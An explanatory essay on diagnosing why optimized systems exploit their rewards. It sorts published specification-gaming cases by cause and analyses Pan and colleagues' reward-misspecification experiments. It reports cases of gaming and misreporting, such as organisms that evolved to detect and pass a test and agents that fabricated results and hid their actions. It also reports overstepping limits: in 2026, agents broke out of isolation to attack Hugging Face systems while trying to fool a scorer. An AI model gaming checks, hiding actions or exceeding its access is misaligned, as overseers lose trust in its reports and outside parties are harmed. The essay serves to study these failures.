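Each safeguard repairs a particular fault, so an engineer whose robot has just broken a vase needs to know which fault caused it. Omission is the obvious explanation because her reward has no term for vases, but a dirty camera could also have caused the accident, and adding a reward term would not fix the camera.

### Seven faults that can look alike

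Most of the documented cases come from two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains first-hand stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures by keeping the highest scorers, so the score acts as a reward. *Specification Gaming Examples* is a spreadsheet of 62 cases. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss the causes of exploits, which they call specification gaming.

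Between them, the collections contain a case of each of these faults:

1. The reward omits a variable that never varied in the settings the designer had in mind. An evolutionary program designed a system of lenses that beat two earlier families of solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to limit the thickness.
2. The reward omits a variable that varied all along without the designer noticing that it mattered. A program learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for staying upright and for progress towards a goal, but lost nothing for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles around the goal. An untrained rider must have moved away from the goal constantly, so the gap was there to see.
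3. The reward is a tradeoff proxy, with the wrong weights. A soccer robot got extra reward for touching the ball, as a step towards playing well, and learned to vibrate against the ball as fast as it could.
4. The reward measures a variable badly, or the machine can interfere with the measurement. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.
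5. The simulator or the code has a bug. A program that evolved to brake aircraft on a carrier applied forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded zero stress on the plane. The bug can also be in the reward itself. In one case, a coding error flipped the sign of a language model's reward, and the model learned to write fluent obscenities.
6. The designer had the system learn the reward from people's judgments, and it learned them wrongly. An agent playing the Atari game Hero learned to shoot so that it barely missed a spider, because its reward model scored near misses as if they were hits.
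7. The reward is right, but the system learned something else. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Edible and poisonous items always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the food and reversed whatever had happened last time. They scored well, but would have failed as soon as the order changed.

In the sixth fault, the reward may include something it shouldn't, which is the reverse of an omission. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour. Suppose α is 0.6. A careful answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 scores 0.62, and a flattering one with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 scores 0.66. Optimization picks the flattering answer, although the reward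 does include acceptability. The designer needs to remove s from the reward, and adding a term for a missing variable wouldn't help.

### Adding the variable and optimizing again

The deciding test for omission is to add the suspected variable to the reward, optimize again and see whether the failure goes away. A check that needs no training should come first. The engineer uses the original reward to score both what the robot did and what she wanted it to do in the same setting. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the reward did not favour the failure, and she should look at what the robot perceived or learned. With the food networks, for example, telling the items apart scores higher than alternating once the items arrive in random order. In the room with the vase, the straight path scores 400 and the detour 360, so the reward may still be the cause.

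The full test then has four steps:

1. Train several robots on the original reward and count how often the failure appears.
2. Add a term for the suspected variable, with a weight large enough to outweigh anything the robot could gain by failing. Change nothing else.
3. Optimize at least as hard as before.
4. Count the failures again, and look at what the robot does instead.

The first step is to guard against luck, because some failures are rare. When OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, the hiders learned "in rare cases" to grab a box and run away endlessly, because nothing in their reward discouraged them from leaving the play area. If a failure appears in one run out of ten, an engineer who adds a useless term to the reward will still see no failures in ten runs about a third of the time. She needs 29 runs without a failure to bring that chance below 5%.

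The weight in the second step is for diagnosis, and she can use a different one in the final reward. With the 50-point penalty from earlier, the robot still breaks the vase in a two-hour shift. If she used that penalty for the test, she would wrongly conclude that the missing term hadn't caused the breakage. The third step matters because a new term can slow down learning. A half-trained robot may leave the vase alone only because it hasn't yet found the straight path.

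Even if adding a penalty makes the failure disappear, omission may not be the best diagnosis. A penalty on large braking forces would probably have stopped the aircraft program from overflowing the simulator, but the score already included mechanical stress, and only the arithmetic was wrong. The engineer should also test other repairs one at a time, such as correcting the arithmetic without changing the reward. If the original reward produces good behaviour once the simulator works, the bug was the cause.

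The test identifies what is wrong with a reward but doesn't explain why the designer wrote it that way. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces misspecified rewards to designers' mistaken beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to work out what it will do. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe researchers who disabled a robot arm's gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push a box around. The arm learned to force the gripper open by hitting the box. *Expectation Alignment* also covers cases where no reward would produce what the designer expects both in the world she imagines and in the world the agent encounters. Adding variables to the reward won't fix the failure in these cases, so she has to change her expectations or the machine.

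### What happened when designers repaired their scores

Designers have often run a rough version of this test by changing a score and rerunning the search, with mixed results.

In the 1990s Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping for inventive ways of walking. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. He stopped the exploit by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

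Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. This first repair got rid of the motionless towers, which confirmed what had caused them, but the new score measured jumping no better than the old one.

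Similar bugs can keep appearing after each fix. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own model of the forces. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search broke another physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating during it. When he made the test look like the normal environment, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed. He succeeded on his third attempt by tracking replication rates along each family line in the normal environment.

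Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can typically fix reward hacking by modifying the objective, and these stories support that. But the stories come from small systems whose failures were easy to see, and researchers who never found the cause of a failure had no such story to submit.

### Nine rewards with known faults

The cause of a failure is easier to establish if the experimenter creates the fault. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, an agent controls a few cars among human-like drivers. In the COVID environment, it raises, lowers or keeps the current level of social distancing, out of five, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the other two, it plays the Atari game Riverraid and gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. For each environment,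 they wrote down a true reward, trained agents on altered versions of it, and scored the results by the true one.

The nine altered rewards fall into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. An ontologically misspecified reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

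| Environment | Fault in the reward | Type | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
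| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival and penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell under one of the four misweighted rewards and four of the other five. Those five rewards each omit part of the true reward, such as the time a car spends waiting to merge or the price of insulin. This fits the earlier finding that a small weight on a variable can protect it much better than no weight. But the evidence is thin. If the type of fault made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the omission argument would still occur by chance about one time in six. Pan and colleagues also chose how wrong to make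 the weights, and more extreme weights might have done more damage.

The paper may also undercount the harm from wrong weights. Its table marks the reward that undervalued smooth movement in Riverraid as harmless, but that label is based on comparing networks of different sizes. When an agent was trained on this reward for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell. For a later test, one of the paper's authors labelled agents by comparing their true reward with that of other agents. Among the agents with clear labels, 7 of 10 were problematic under one misweighted traffic reward and 9 of 12 under the other.

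Behaviour often changed abruptly as the networks grew. With average speed as the reward, small networks let the controlled cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped those cars on the ramp and left the people in them stuck. The many cars on the main road then drove faster, which raised the average speed. Similar jumps occurred under four of the nine rewards. So if a robot fails after an upgrade, an omission may be the cause even if the old robot behaved well under the same reward. The engineer should also run the test at the size where the failure appeared, since a smaller system might pass with or without the new term.

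A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't rule out an omission as the cause of a failure. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in most cases, but true reward still fell. The correlation was lower in fully trained agents than in agents from the first 1% of training.

Two of the cases are side effects. With political cost missing from its reward, the larger network tightened restrictions early and kept both the use of intensive care and the average level of restriction low, as the reward specified. The harm was that people faced strict rules while the hospitals still looked empty. The larger insulin network lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32 and found the larger network's treatment more expensive, so it used over 4,200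 extra units for each visit it prevented. Many people would accept early restrictions, and a patient with good insurance might prefer the safer treatment. Both outcomes count as harm only under the true rewards that Pan and colleagues assumed.

### Sorting the published cases

Each published case can be sorted by the repair it needs. The questions below come in a fixed order, and the first "yes" decides:

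1. Would the intended behaviour have scored higher in the setting where the system fails? Then the system learned something else.
2. Would the failure go away if the simulator and code worked as the designer believed? Then the cause is a bug.
3. Would it go away if an existing term measured properly what it was meant to measure? Then the cause is a faulty measurement, or an error in a learned reward if a model produced the score.
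4. Would it go away with different weights on the existing terms? Then the weights were wrong.

If every answer is no, the case counts as an omission, and the reward needs a new term. Considering every rival explanation first biases the diagnosis against omission.

The table applies this rule to 25 cases that are described clearly enough to sort. The sorting is an interpretation of short published accounts, and none of the sources sorts its cases this way. For most cases, nobody has reported the experiment that would confirm the sorting.

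| Cause | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted variable | CoastRunners boat; 20-metre lens; implausible underground rock layers; sorting program that returns an empty list; hide-and-seek agents that run away; bicycle that circles its goal; line-following robot that reverses along a straight; pancake robot that throws its pancake | 8 |
| Faulty or manipulable measurement | Lego brick; creatures that fall instead of walking; creatures that pole-vault instead of jumping; program that deletes the files holding the right answers; backwards vacuum cleaner; organisms that stop replicating when tested | 6 |
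| Simulator or code bug | Aircraft brakes; swimming creatures that twitch to gain energy; superimposed carbon atoms; endless points in the Atari game Q*bert; tic-tac-toe player that crashes its opponents; flipped sign in a language model's reward | 6 |
| Error in a learned reward | Near misses in Hero; robot arm that fools an image classifier; robot hand that moves between the camera and an object to look as if it is holding it | 3 |
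| Wrong weights | Soccer robot | 1 |
| System learned something else | Food networks | 1 |

Omission accounts for 8 of the 25. In four of those, the omitted quantity had probably never varied much in anything the designers considered. For example, human programmers don't write sorting programs that throw away the list, so the tests checked only whether the output was in order. In the other four (the boat, the bicycle, the line follower and the pancake), the omitted quantity must have varied from the start of training.

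Whether a failure counts as caused by omission depends on the rule used to decide, as the Lego robot shows. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only a finished stack, so they added rewards for intermediate steps, including lifting the brick. They report that the arm flipped the brick over because they had calculated the lifting reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. On this account, the cause was a faulty measurement, and the repair was a better reference point.

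Krakovna and colleagues describe the same failure as missing criteria. They write that a fuller reward would also require the top of the brick to be above its bottom, and the bottom to line up with the top of the other brick. Either repair would probably work, so re-optimizing could not show which description is right. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the intermediate rewards, using only the reward for a finished stack. To do this, they started some training runs partway through a successful attempt by an arm that could already do the task.

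An added term would fix three more of the measurement failures. The walking and jumping creatures could lose points for starting out tall, and the vacuum cleaner for collisions at the back. If these and the Lego brick count as omissions, the total rises to 12 of 25.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but no direct reward for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward, meaning extra reward given on the way to a goal. If finishing also earned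 points, the fault was in the weights rather than an omission. OpenAI's account suggests that finishing did not earn points. The post recommends learning from demonstrations or human feedback but does not report retraining the agent with a reward for progress, so classifying the failure as an omission remains an inference.

These collections are not random samples of failures, and they are biased in different directions. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. *Specification Gaming Examples* accepts submissions through an online form, and people are more likely to submit a somersaulting creature than a dull mistake in a weight. Games and simulators also have exploitable bugs that a warehouse doesn't have, although Krakovna and colleagues argue that real systems have equivalents, such as a traffic network whose designer assumed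 that it had no security holes. The choice of 25 cases adds its own bias, since about 20 of the 62 entries in the full spreadsheet seem to involve a flaw in a simulator, game or program, a larger share than in the table.

The known cases probably don't include omissions whose damage is hard to notice. Anyone watching a boat go in circles can see that something is wrong, but people may never notice a loss in something nobody measures.

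### Agents that gamed tests in 2026

More recent cases involve general-purpose AI agents, and their causes are much harder to establish. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a report on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped restricted environments, some fabricated results and some tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

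The largest published case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' computer security skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

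METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task.

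The story fits the argument from omission. A reward for passing tests that did not cover damage to other people's systems would leave that damage unmentioned. Breaking into those systems could help the agents pass, which would couple the damage to the reward, and the agents were capable enough to break in.

Other causes could also explain the failure. Suppose a training reward gives 1 point for passing a test and deducts 0.2 for breaking the rules. On a task that an agent can pass 80% of the time honestly and 90% of the time by cheating, honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 0.7. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing and cheating still earns 0.7. The penalty deters cheating on the ordinary task but is too small to deter it on the impossible one, where the result looks just like an omission. Alternatively, the training rewards may have penalized cheating but failed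 to detect it. Or the models may have learned a general habit of getting a passing score by any means, which persisted in a test that was not training them.

Some of METR's evidence also complicates the view that each agent simply maximizes its own score. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the others. This may be partly because certain agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, since they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer. METR understands that OpenAI had not built that check.

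OpenAI has not published the rewards it used in training, and METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, so the cause is still undetermined. Fixing the impossible tasks might prevent a repeat in that test without changing whatever led the agents to cheat.

According to The Decoder, METR says a proper investigation would need independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. Removing data is similar to the re-optimization test. If the cheating disappeared after the tasks that rewarded it were removed from training, that would implicate the rewards on those tasks. Researchers would still have to read those rewards, or train again with an added penalty, to decide whether the rewards left out the harm or undervalued it. METR acknowledges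 that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### How much omission explains

Omission explains a minority of the sorted exploits under the strict rule and about half under the looser one, though biases in the collections make that range uncertain. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, four of the five rewards that did damage left something out, but the researchers built those faults in. An engineer who finds an exploit should probably check the measurements and the code before looking for a missing variable, because those checks are quick and faults there are common.

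The published lists collect exploits, so they contain little about side effects. The closest entry describes a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead.

Every side effect involves an omission by definition, but optimization didn't necessarily cause the harm. A robot may break glass because it has never seen glass before. The clearest cases in which an omission led to a side effect come from experiments whose designers removed the variable from the reward themselves, such as those with the COVID and insulin rewards or the green cells in SafeLife.

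In the office tasks described earlier, many of the agents' unauthorized changes did not help with the task. Adding a penalty and training again would probably reduce these changes whether they came from optimization pressure or from habit, so the re-optimization test can't show which was the cause. Varying the optimization strength while keeping the reward fixed might. If the changes increase the reward, further training should make them more common. If the agent just picked up a habit from human writing, further training should leave their frequency about the same, or reduce it if the extra steps lower the reward.
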